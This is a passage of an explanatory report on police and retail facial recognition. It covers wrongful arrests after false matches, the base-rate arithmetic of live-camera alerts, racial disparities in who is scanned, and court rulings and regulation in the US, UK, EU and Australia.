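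The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, whose sergeant had run the search in Dillon's case, also used face recognition and a photo line-up to link Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, to a car theft. It had him arrested and brought to Florida, and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*).

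In a Maryland case, the police got a suspect's name from a bank instead of running a face recognition search themselves. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a white woman living in Oklahoma. Yu and Wessler report that the bank told one county's police that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that somebody had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photos themselves, thought the women looked alike and obtained warrants. Williams spent six months in jail.

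### How many cases are known

On 10 June 2026, the ACLU reported that 15 people were known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). It repeated the figure in Dillon's amended complaint in July. At least one more case, Alain Vizcay Osorio's in Kentucky, has since become prominent, bringing the total to at least 16.

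| Person | Police who sought the arrest | Date of arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three counties in Maryland | June 2021 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 |
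| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | August 2024 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | 2024 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida | August 2025 |
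| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | Date not reported |

Published counts differ because there is no official register, and compilers depend on lawsuits and news reports. The March 2026 figure of at least nine left out several arrests on this list. Some arrests also become public only years later, Christopher Gatlin's after more than three years and Kimberlee Williams's after nearly five. Even careful sources make mistakes. Biometric Update calls Dillon the fifteenth case, but Yu and Wessler had already included him in their list of 14, and Richardson was the fifteenth.

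Compilers must also decide which cases to count. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, says that face recognition wrongly identified him. He never obtained the records he wanted to challenge the search. Neither he nor the two people whose warrants Jefferson Parish withdrew are on the ACLU's list.

Yu and Wessler write that most of the people on their list are Black, but give no exact breakdown. Of the 16 people in the table, at least nine are Black: Parks, Oliver, Robert Williams, Gatlin, Sawyer, Reid, Woodruff, Osorio and Trevis Williams. At least four are white: Kimberlee Williams, Killinger, Dillon and Lipps. Eight of the nine Black people are men.

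### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The cases prove that a false match can lead to the arrest and long detention of an innocent person. They also show that this has happened in many police departments, with different software. To know how often it happens, one would need to fill in the right-hand side of this equation:

known wrongful arrests = searches × P(police accept a wrong candidate) × P(arrest follows) × P(the case becomes public)

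Each probability applies only to searches that passed the previous step. Nobody has national figures for any of the four terms. Florida's statewide system alone handled more than 8,000 searches a month, according to Dillon's first complaint. Dividing a few known arrests by about 100,000 searches a year would give a misleadingly small number, because it would leave out every case that stayed hidden and include searches that returned nobody or never led to an investigation.

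The last term is probably well below 1, because the accused often don't learn that police used face recognition. Reid's warrant mentioned only a source, and two of the three counties that charged Kimberlee Williams may not have known that face recognition was involved. Reid also had a family who could pay for a lawyer in another state. Someone without that help might plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and the false match would then appear in the records as a correct identification.

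At least six of the 16 people lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime. Searches of large databases find lookalikes in distant places, but people who live far away can also prove their innocence more easily. A man falsely matched to a theft in his own neighbourhood may have no bank record or phone location to clear him if he was at home alone that evening. The known cases may therefore underrepresent people who lived near the crime.

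People often cite a remark by Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, in place of the missing rate. He said that if his officers used the technology by itself to identify someone, it would misidentify "96 percent of the time". This was an estimate, not a test result, and it describes unchecked search results. A high figure is unsurprising for software that returns a list. If a search returns 25 faces, at least 24 of them, or 96%, are of the wrong person.

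### Whether error gaps explain who was arrested

Black people make up more than half of the known cases but only about an eighth of the US population. Software that confuses Black faces more often would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. The pattern also depends partly on whether the software uses a threshold.

The table shows what share of the wrong candidates would be Black if Black people made up a quarter of the people police search for and a quarter of the gallery, and if the software never confused people of different races.

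| How the software reports matches | Black share of wrong candidates |
|---|---|
| Anyone above a threshold, equal false match rates | 10% |
| Anyone above a threshold, rate ten times as high for Black people | 53% |
| Always the closest face, whatever its score | 25% |

The first two figures come from the earlier formula for false positives within a group. A tenfold gap, which is within the range NIST measured, would produce roughly the observed share of 9 in 16. But if the software always returns the closest face, as many police systems do, the racial mix of wrong candidates matches the racial mix of the people searched for. If half the searches were for Black people, half the wrong candidates would be Black even with equal error rates.

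Detroit accounts for three of the 16 cases, and more than three-quarters of its residents are Black, so most people its police wrongly arrest by any method are likely to be Black. Without records of whom each department searches for, researchers cannot use the national total to separate the effect of a racial gap in the software's error rate from the effect of where, and for which crimes, police use it.

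Only one of the 16 known American cases involves a Black woman. Yet in the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software, searches for Black women produced false positives about 25 times as often as searches for Black men at a threshold of 0.8. The number of searches can explain this difference. By the arrest figures that the laboratory used, police would search for about nine Black men for every Black woman. If the gallery has the same imbalance, there would be 81 times as many comparisons between Black men as between Black women, so Black men would receive about three times as many false matches despite their lower error rate.

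This explanation applies only to a gallery of arrest photos. A gallery of driving licences contains about as many women as men, so the British software, at the same threshold, would produce nearly three times as many false matches for Black women as for Black men. Some American galleries include licences, so the small number of Black women among the known cases suggests that the American software has a smaller gap in false match rates between the sexes, or that police often work from the closest faces without a strict threshold. With so few cases, it could also be chance.

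The four white people on the list weaken the claim that false matches endanger only Black people, though their cases do not disprove racial bias in the software. All six cases public by August 2023 involved Black people, but several that became public later did not. The change may reflect better software, wider use or changes in which cases lawyers and journalists pursued. It also partly reflects when cases became public, because police had arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021 but her case was still unknown in August 2023.

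Poor police work best explains why these false matches led to arrests. Checking Dillon's distance from the restaurant, Reid's whereabouts and Trevis Williams's height would have cleared them, whatever the software returned. In Reno, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that nothing had corroborated the match, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arrested the most likely match without first investigating for themselves.

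But careless investigation alone does not explain why so many of those arrested are Black. If officers are equally careless with every match, a group that receives more false matches will suffer more false arrests. Who is falsely matched depends on the software and on which searches police run. Better checks would reduce the harm to every group but would not close any gap in false matches.

### Settlements, rulings and what they leave open

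The most specific rules come from the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, which bars Detroit police from asking for an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Police also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they can hold a line-up with someone a search returned. The settlement also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain a warrant. Yu and Wessler describe Indiana's law as a similar protection.

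The rule about line-ups matters because police used a line-up in more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU counts. In a brief in Woodruff's case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive, meaning the procedure itself steers the witness towards one person. As the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation showed, a witness's choice of a lookalike adds much less evidence than it seems to. It does add some, so a strict rule may occasionally prevent the arrest of a guilty person. Police can usually avoid this by looking for phone, payment or travel records first.

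In May 2025, the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office paid Reid $200,000 to settle his lawsuit, without admitting fault. The settlement set no precedent for other cases. The office had never adopted a formal policy on face recognition, according to the lawsuit, though it had used the technology since at least 2019. In January 2023, after Reid's release, a deputy chief reminded commanders that a match needs supporting evidence.

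In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a detective, Ryan Kilmer, could be sued for jailing a man named Osorio. Florence police were looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque, and Kilmer used face recognition to identify him as Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes an allegation that the software had also returned a second man, who looked very different from Osorio apart from being Black and having facial hair. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

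Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge has decided only that the lawsuit may continue, and other courts do not have to follow his ruling.

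The principle was already familiar to the police. Florence's policy treated a match as a lead, and a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of evidence required for an arrest. After the ruling, officers who ignore such policies could face more serious consequences.

It would not clearly have protected Dillon, Woodruff or Robert Williams, because in each case a witness had chosen the photo, which an officer could argue was corroboration. The Detroit rule closes that gap, but it binds only one department. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions ban police use of face recognition, several states restrict it, and a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

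Lipps sued Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), and the case may lead to more rulings. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by 2 December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

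None of these rules works if the judge who signs the warrant doesn't know that software supplied the name. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. In Jefferson Parish, one judge signed warrants against three people for the same theft, and each warrant cited "a credible source". If police had been required to disclose the search, the quality of the image and the other candidates, that judge would have had a reason to ask for more evidence.

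## False alerts from live cameras and shop systems

In the American arrests, police compared a picture of a culprit with a gallery after the crime. Live face recognition instead checks a watchlist against a crowd of people who have done nothing to attract attention. In London, as the law firm CMS explains in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, an officer on the street assesses whether each alert's match is "viable". If a face triggers no alert, the system immediately deletes its template and blurs the face in the footage officers watch.

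An officer who gets a live alert has to decide what to do before the person walks away, and people rely more on software when they have less time. But the officer can ask the person for a name, which a detective working from a photo cannot do. An innocent passer-by is therefore usually only stopped and questioned after a false alert, while people have spent months in jail after a false match in a retrospective search. Shops run similar systems with their own lists of suspected thieves, and a guard can tell a customer to leave without any evidence of a crime.

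### Why a tiny error rate can make many alerts false

Suppose a million people walk past a camera, and the system flags 90% of those on the watchlist and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
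| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. In general,

share of alerts that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + t·p]

where p is the share of passers-by who are on the list, f is the chance that the system flags someone who is not on it, and t is the chance that it spots someone who is.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, gives a more alarming example. If a camera scans 100,000 people, only one of them a suspect, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 99% of its alerts will be false. The arithmetic is right, but recent police trials have had far lower error rates. In Western Australia the rate was about 0.00065%, which would give an average of 0.65 false alerts in that crowd. Over many such crowds, about four in ten alerts would still be false because suspects are so rare.

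Doubling the length of a watchlist roughly doubles the false alerts. If the added people are as likely to walk past the camera as those already listed, it also doubles the correct alerts, so the share that are false stays about the same. Adding people who live in another city produces almost nothing but false alerts.

Two London trials show how much the results of live facial recognition depend on the crowd. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Rail police scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that they got one false match and made no arrests directly from face recognition. Their system had an excellent error rate, wrongly flagging at most 1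 face in 500,000, but it gave officers almost nothing to act on.

### Results from London, Essex and Western Australia

The table compares the false alerts that three police forces reported.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | at least 972 | 10 | about 3 | at most 1% |
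| Essex Police, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6% |
| Western Australia Police, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 3.1% |

The numbers of faces and false alerts in London come from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The minimum number of alerts is calculated by assuming that each of the 962 arrests in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) followed a correct alert. In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police gave a slightly higher number, 12 false alerts for "last year", also from more than three million faces. The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), which counts match attempts rather than faces.

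The Western Australian trial was the first of its kind in Australia. Police parked a marked vehicle with cameras at 43 locations and compared passers-by with an alert list of wanted people, missing people and others of interest to them. On its page *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the WA Police Force reports nine incorrect alerts, or 0.00065% of all faces scanned, and presents this rate as a sign of high accuracy. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) also gives the incorrect alerts as a share of all alerts, which is 3.08%.

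Both calculations are correct. The police figure gives a passer-by's risk of a false alert, about 1 in 153,000, while the other gives the chance that an alert an officer has just received is wrong, 1 in 32. The police figure is poor evidence that the system works, though, because a system that never raised an alert would have an error rate of zero. *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026), from the Perth radio station RTRFM, objected to interim results on similar grounds, arguing that the numbers of scans, alerts and arrests were not necessarily a full account of the trial.

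The average of 3% also hides differences between crowds. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or 1 per 15,000 faces, compared with 1 per 4,200 at the other deployments. If false alerts were as common per face at the show as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 alerts, or about 10%, would have been false. An officer at the fair would then have had more reason to doubt an alert than an officer elsewhere using the same system.

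A correct alert may identify someone whom police do not want to arrest. Half of the Western Australian alerts identified registered sex offenders, whom officers then approached. In London, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. These figures also exclude people on the list whom the system failed to recognise. Nobody knows how many it missed, and a force can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, which makes the system miss more people on the list.

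### What ten false alerts can show about race

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Whether the imbalance is statistically significant depends on how many of the ten alerts we would expect to involve Black people if the software treated every group alike.

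Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, but that is a poor estimate of their share of the crowds and watchlists in these deployments. As in a police search, the number of false alerts within a group also depends on how many of its members pass the cameras and how many are on the watchlist. If 40% of passers-by and half the watchlist were Black, and false matches occurred only within groups, then with equal error rates 40% of false alerts would be for Black people. The next table gives the chance that at least eight out of ten false alerts would be for Black people, for different expected shares.

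| Expected share with equal error rates | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.0004% |
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

By the usual 5% standard, the force is right only if about half of the false alerts would be expected to involve Black people anyway. That could be the case if its watchlists and deployment areas are heavily Black, but then those choices explain the burden on Black Londoners. Otherwise, the software or some other feature of the deployments is a more likely cause of the imbalance than chance. The calculation treats the ten alerts as independent, so it would overstate the evidence against chance if the same person had set off several of them.

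Ten false alerts are also far too few to measure an error gap. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of false alerts involving Black people runs from 44% to 97%. If equal error rates would give a share of 40%, software that misidentified Black faces twice as often would raise it to 57%. The force would need about 65 false alerts, or roughly six years' worth at the present rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It could learn more, and sooner, by publishing the ethnic makeup of its watchlists and of the crowds it scans.

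In its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), the WA Police Force promised to monitor its alert list, alerts, arrests and complaints by ethnicity, and to review its thresholds or locations if it found a disproportion. The force's headline results give no ethnic breakdown, but its internal evaluation is still under way. There were only nine false alerts, so the ethnic makeup of the list would be more informative than the ethnicity of the people wrongly flagged.

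### Laboratory tests at different thresholds

Because false alerts in the street are rare, police point to laboratory tests. The National Physical Laboratory has tested two live systems using the same method and data: NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC and used by the Metropolitan Police, and Corsight's system, which Essex Police used. Western Australia's police have not named their supplier, but Biometric Update noticed an NEC logo in their information video and reports that their privacy assessment covers NEC's software.

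The laboratory tested NeoFace in 2023 and later tested Corsight's Apollo 4. In the Corsight test, it compared groups at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 people. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups in false positives or correct identifications at 55 and 63, but makes no such claim for 50. The WA Police Force cites tests by the laboratory and NIST as showing "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments", without giving figures.

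The Corsight results are a good reason for police to avoid the loosest of the three settings. Other live systems set their thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. Some British police systems use 0.6, and *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a set of British government data, lists 0.64 for cameras that scanned 2,038 faces at the port of Holyhead during a three-day deployment and raised no alerts.

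Laboratory tests are weaker evidence that the software is equally accurate for every group. As with the British police database software, a strict threshold can remove nearly all false positives from a test and leave too few to compare between groups. At the Western Australian rate, a test with 4,000 passes in front of a camera would produce an average of 0.03 false alerts. It would probably record none for any group, even if one group's true rate was ten times another's. A longer watchlist would produce more false alerts to compare, but one ten times as long would raise the average only to about 0.3. A finding of no statistically significant difference between groups at a strict threshold therefore means that false alerts should be rare for everyone, but the few that remain could still fall mostly on one group.

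The WA Police Force treats a high threshold as a safeguard that "stabilises performance across demographic groups". A high threshold reduces the number of people wrongly stopped in each group, but it can also widen the ratio between groups, according to the earlier bell-curve calculation. This effect could explain the eight out of ten in London just as well as an unlucky year or a skewed watchlist could.

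### Rite Aid and shop systems

Shops have far weaker safeguards than police. For example, between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people it suspected of repeated shoplifting. When the software flagged customers, staff confronted them and sometimes banned them from the store. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

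The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. It also found that the company had not taken proper precautions before introducing the system. It banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to the company's decision to put the cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, and partly to poor photos and badly trained staff. The number of false alerts in an area depends on how many people the cameras scan there multiplied by the false positive rate. If a chain had cameras in 60 stores in non-white areas and 40 in white areas, all equally busy and with the same false positive rate, 60% of the false alerts would occur in non-white areas. If the rate were twice as high in the non-white areas,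 that share would rise to 75%.

Dimmer lighting or a longer list of suspects could raise the rate of false alerts in some stores, so a higher rate does not prove that the software confused Black and Asian faces more often. The cause made little difference to the customers, but it affects the remedy, since a better algorithm would not correct the choice of neighbourhoods where the system was used. Poor photos are especially harmful on a watchlist because the system compares them with every customer who comes in, whereas a poor probe image in a police search affects only that search.

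A regulator's investigation revealed Rite Aid's errors. Foodstuffs North Island's more recent trial in New Zealand supermarkets had an independent evaluator, but the company gathered no evidence on whether its use of facial recognition discriminated by race, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. If a shop doesn't record the ethnicity of the people it wrongly flags, neither the shop nor its critics can tell whether it has the same problem as Rite Aid.

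### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024 a live camera near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. The software had matched him to his brother. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). William Page of Birmingham Law School writes on the legal blog Inforrm that the brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson.

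This false match shows a weakness in relying on an officer to check the software's results. The officer compared two faces that were similar, and Thompson then had to persuade the police that he was somebody else. The match is not evidence that the software works worse on Black faces, because brothers look alike regardless of the training data.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the court to rule that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live cameras was unlawful. They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for, which would breach the rights to private life, free expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. They did not argue that the technology itself was unlawful. The policy dated from September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson.

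The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Under the policy, police may use live cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. According to Page, the force finds crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons, scoring each one using three years of crime data, and selecting those in the top quarter of each local command's area. Police can also draw on "operational experience", which the judges took to mean the force's collective knowledge and not an officer's hunch. They found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, unlike those in the earlier *Bridges* case, where it was unclear who could be on a watchlist or where police could use the cameras.

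On race, the claimants argued that the policy could lead police to use the cameras disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations. They did not bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. The High Court accepted that a policy authorising discriminatory decisions could be unlawful, but the claimants' arguments and evidence did not persuade it. Page quotes the court's remark that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the equality point. CMS reads the judgment as leaving room for a discrimination claim supported by proper evidence.

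The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the judgment an important victory for public safety and described the technology as highly accurate. But the judges said they were not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool. They did not decide whether the policy was necessary or proportionate, whether the software makes more errors for some racial groups than for others, or whether any particular deployment was justified. They also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling the matter speculation. By then the police had finished a pilot in Croydon with cameras on lampposts and buildings, described in Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. They plan to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

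A future claimant would need evidence that was missing from the Thompson case: where police used the cameras, who lives in and passes through those places, who was on each watchlist, and whom the system wrongly flagged. The force holds the watchlists and alert records, so campaigners can't easily gather this evidence without its cooperation.

### British plans and European limits

New legislation could require police to keep and publish such records. The British government's response to its consultation, published on 4 November 2026, proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office says the planned oversight body will take over and expand the work of existing regulators, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The framework will also include measures to make the rules for private companies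 consistent with those for police, which could affect shops. The proposals are high-level, so how well they protect people from false alerts will depend on details such as who sets the thresholds and whether forces must report errors by ethnic group.

The European Union has stricter limits. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use an exception, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. London's routine patrols of crime hotspots and Western Australia's checks on registered sex offenders would be hard to fit into these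 exceptions. The ban does not apply to shops, which mainly have to comply with data protection law.

The EU's approach should reduce false alerts even if the software stays the same, because police scan fewer people and compare them with shorter lists. If officers also have good reason to expect the person they are looking for to be there, a larger share of the alerts will be correct.

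## When racial profiling comes from who is scanned

If police scan some groups more than others, false alerts can be racially unequal even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. For any group,

false flags per resident = scans per resident × false positive rate

The false positive rate here is the share of scans of innocent people that wrongly flag them. Suppose a town has two groups of 100,000 residents each, and police have no reason to look for any of them.

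| Situation | Scans, group A | Scans, group B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | False flags, A | False flags, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the error rates differ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 10 | 20 |
| Only the scans differ | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 1% | 10 | 40 |
| Both differ | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 2% | 10 | 80 |

Police scan group B four times as often as group A, and the software's error rate is twice as high for group B, so group B gets eight times as many false flags. If the vendor removed the error gap, group B would still get four times as many. Perfect software would produce no false flags, but police would still be scanning group B four times as often. If officers choose whom to scan partly by race, that is racial profiling under the UN committee's definition, regardless of the software's results.

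### Phone scans in South Wales

In 2025, South Wales Police officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under 10. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of residents. Big Brother Watch obtained the figures under freedom of information law. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report on them.

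Per resident, officers scanned people from ethnic minorities about 4.2 times as often as white people. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of those arrested in the area. Relative to the number of arrests in each group, officers scanned people from ethnic minorities about 2.6 times as often as white people.

The comparison with residents shows how often each community is scanned relative to its size, but it can't show whether officers chose people unfairly. It counts residents whom police seldom meet and leaves out visitors. If officers used the app mostly in Cardiff, which is more diverse than the rest of the area, more than 7% of the people they scanned would be from minorities even if they ignored race. People who are arrested are more like the people police deal with than residents are, but arrests also depend on police decisions. If officers arrest people from minorities too readily, a comparison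 with arrests understates the bias.

American studies have found both problems. *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024), which uses arrest data from Cincinnati, criticises simple comparisons with population because they ignore factors such as directed patrols and prolific offenders. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that police arrested 57% of white offenders and 43% of Black offenders in recorded simple assaults. Much of that difference came from where the assaults happened, since the gap within 14 large cities averaged only 4 points. Arrests can therefore understate a group's share of offending as well as overstate it. The best comparison group for the Welsh scans would be the people officers met who could not or would not say who they were.

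The numbers are small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. About 65 of the 271 people scanned (24%) were from ethnic minorities. If their share of scans had matched their share of arrests, the number would have been about 30. If each scan was a separate decision, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from 19% to 29%.

The numbers are too small to break down much further, which matters because officers used the app for very different reasons. More than half the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. Some were of people who seemed at risk of harming themselves or someone else, and about one in ten was of a suspected missing person. Officers also used the app about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died. A racial gap among suspects would be much better evidence of profiling than a gap among missing people or people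 who had died.

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, used a test that needs no population figure. They collected records of over 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 American states and examined how often searches found contraband. If officers search one group on weaker grounds, those searches should find contraband less often. They concluded that officers required less evidence to search Black and Hispanic drivers than white drivers.

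South Wales Police could apply a similar test by comparing scan outcomes across ethnic groups. For all groups combined, police made arrests after 48% of matches and took no further action after a third. The comparison could mislead, though, because a scan can find a match only if police already hold the person's photo. A group with many custody photos could have a high match rate even if officers scanned its members on weak grounds.

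The force accepts that the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach. It points out that the number of scans is small and that officers respond to individual circumstances. Even if officers do so in every scan, a series of individually reasonable decisions can still produce a biased pattern. Big Brother Watch says data from an earlier trial also showed disproportionate scanning of ethnic minorities.

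Software errors can explain very little here. At a false positive rate of 1%, 65 scans a year would produce about two false matches every three years. The scans could become more frequent, though, since the South Wales and Gwent forces have trained more than 500 officers to use the app (Peters, *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app*).

### How arrest photos fill the gallery

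The Welsh app compares each face with custody photos and other databases. Software that searches only custody photos can never return someone whom police have never arrested, so past policing determines who can become a false match. Using the earlier approximation for searches, the formula for phone scans becomes

false flags per resident ≈ scans per resident × the group's gallery entries × FMR

If the South Wales gallery had the same ethnic mix as the area's 2025 arrests, it would contain about 1.6 times as many minority faces as a gallery that reflected the population. People from minorities would then have about 1.6 times as many false matches per scan as they would with the representative gallery.

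Even in a gallery skewed by past policing, minority people would not necessarily have more false matches than white people. About 89% of the photos would show white people, so a white person would have about eight times as many possible lookalikes. If false matches occur only within groups, minority people would have a higher false positive rate per scan only if the software confused their faces more than about eight times as often per comparison. NIST has measured gaps that large, so the size of the error gap still matters in such a gallery.

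Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how such a skew arises. They used anonymised smartphone data to map the movements of nearly 10,000 police officers in 21 of America's largest cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, or about 18% more in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black than in one that is 10% Black. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for population density, income and crime.

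Police presence statistically explained 57% of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. This is an association, and police may also go where they expect to make arrests. But if residents of two neighbourhoods commit the same minor offences, the neighbourhood with more patrols will probably produce more arrest photos. A photo taken after an arrest for disorderly conduct can then turn up years later in a search for a robber.

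Cutting patrols would also have drawbacks. The University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed* reports that larger police forces reduced homicides in most cities and that Black Americans benefited most per head. But in the cities with the largest Black populations, hiring more officers disproportionately increased low-level arrests without equal gains in safety.

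A police force can reduce the problem without changing its patrols by deleting photos it has no right to keep. Big Brother Watch says South Wales Police searches thousands of unlawfully held photos with every scan. A gallery of driving licence photos would be less skewed by past arrests because it would include most adults, but it would expose millions of people who have never been arrested to false matches.

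The gallery is easy to confuse with the training data. More Black faces in the training data tend to reduce false matches of Black people, while more Black faces in the gallery increase them. Scientific American's *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart* confuses the two when it attributes skewed algorithms partly to the large number of Black people in mugshot databases.

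### Face scans in US immigration stops

American immigration agents use phone scans on a much larger scale. Cox describes how an agent points a phone at someone's face, and the Mobile Fortify app searches government databases and returns the person's biographical details and any deportation order. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group, people cannot opt out, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police try on demand facial recognition app* reports that the Welsh forces say they do not keep photos taken with their app.

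ICE has told members of Congress that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. Yet 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony that the app returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman detained in a raid in Oregon. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent* adds that she was in handcuffs and that the agent moved her head between the two photos. The agent testified to not knowing which result was correct. Agents' grounds for detaining her included that she spoke Spanish and was with people they suspected of being noncitizens.

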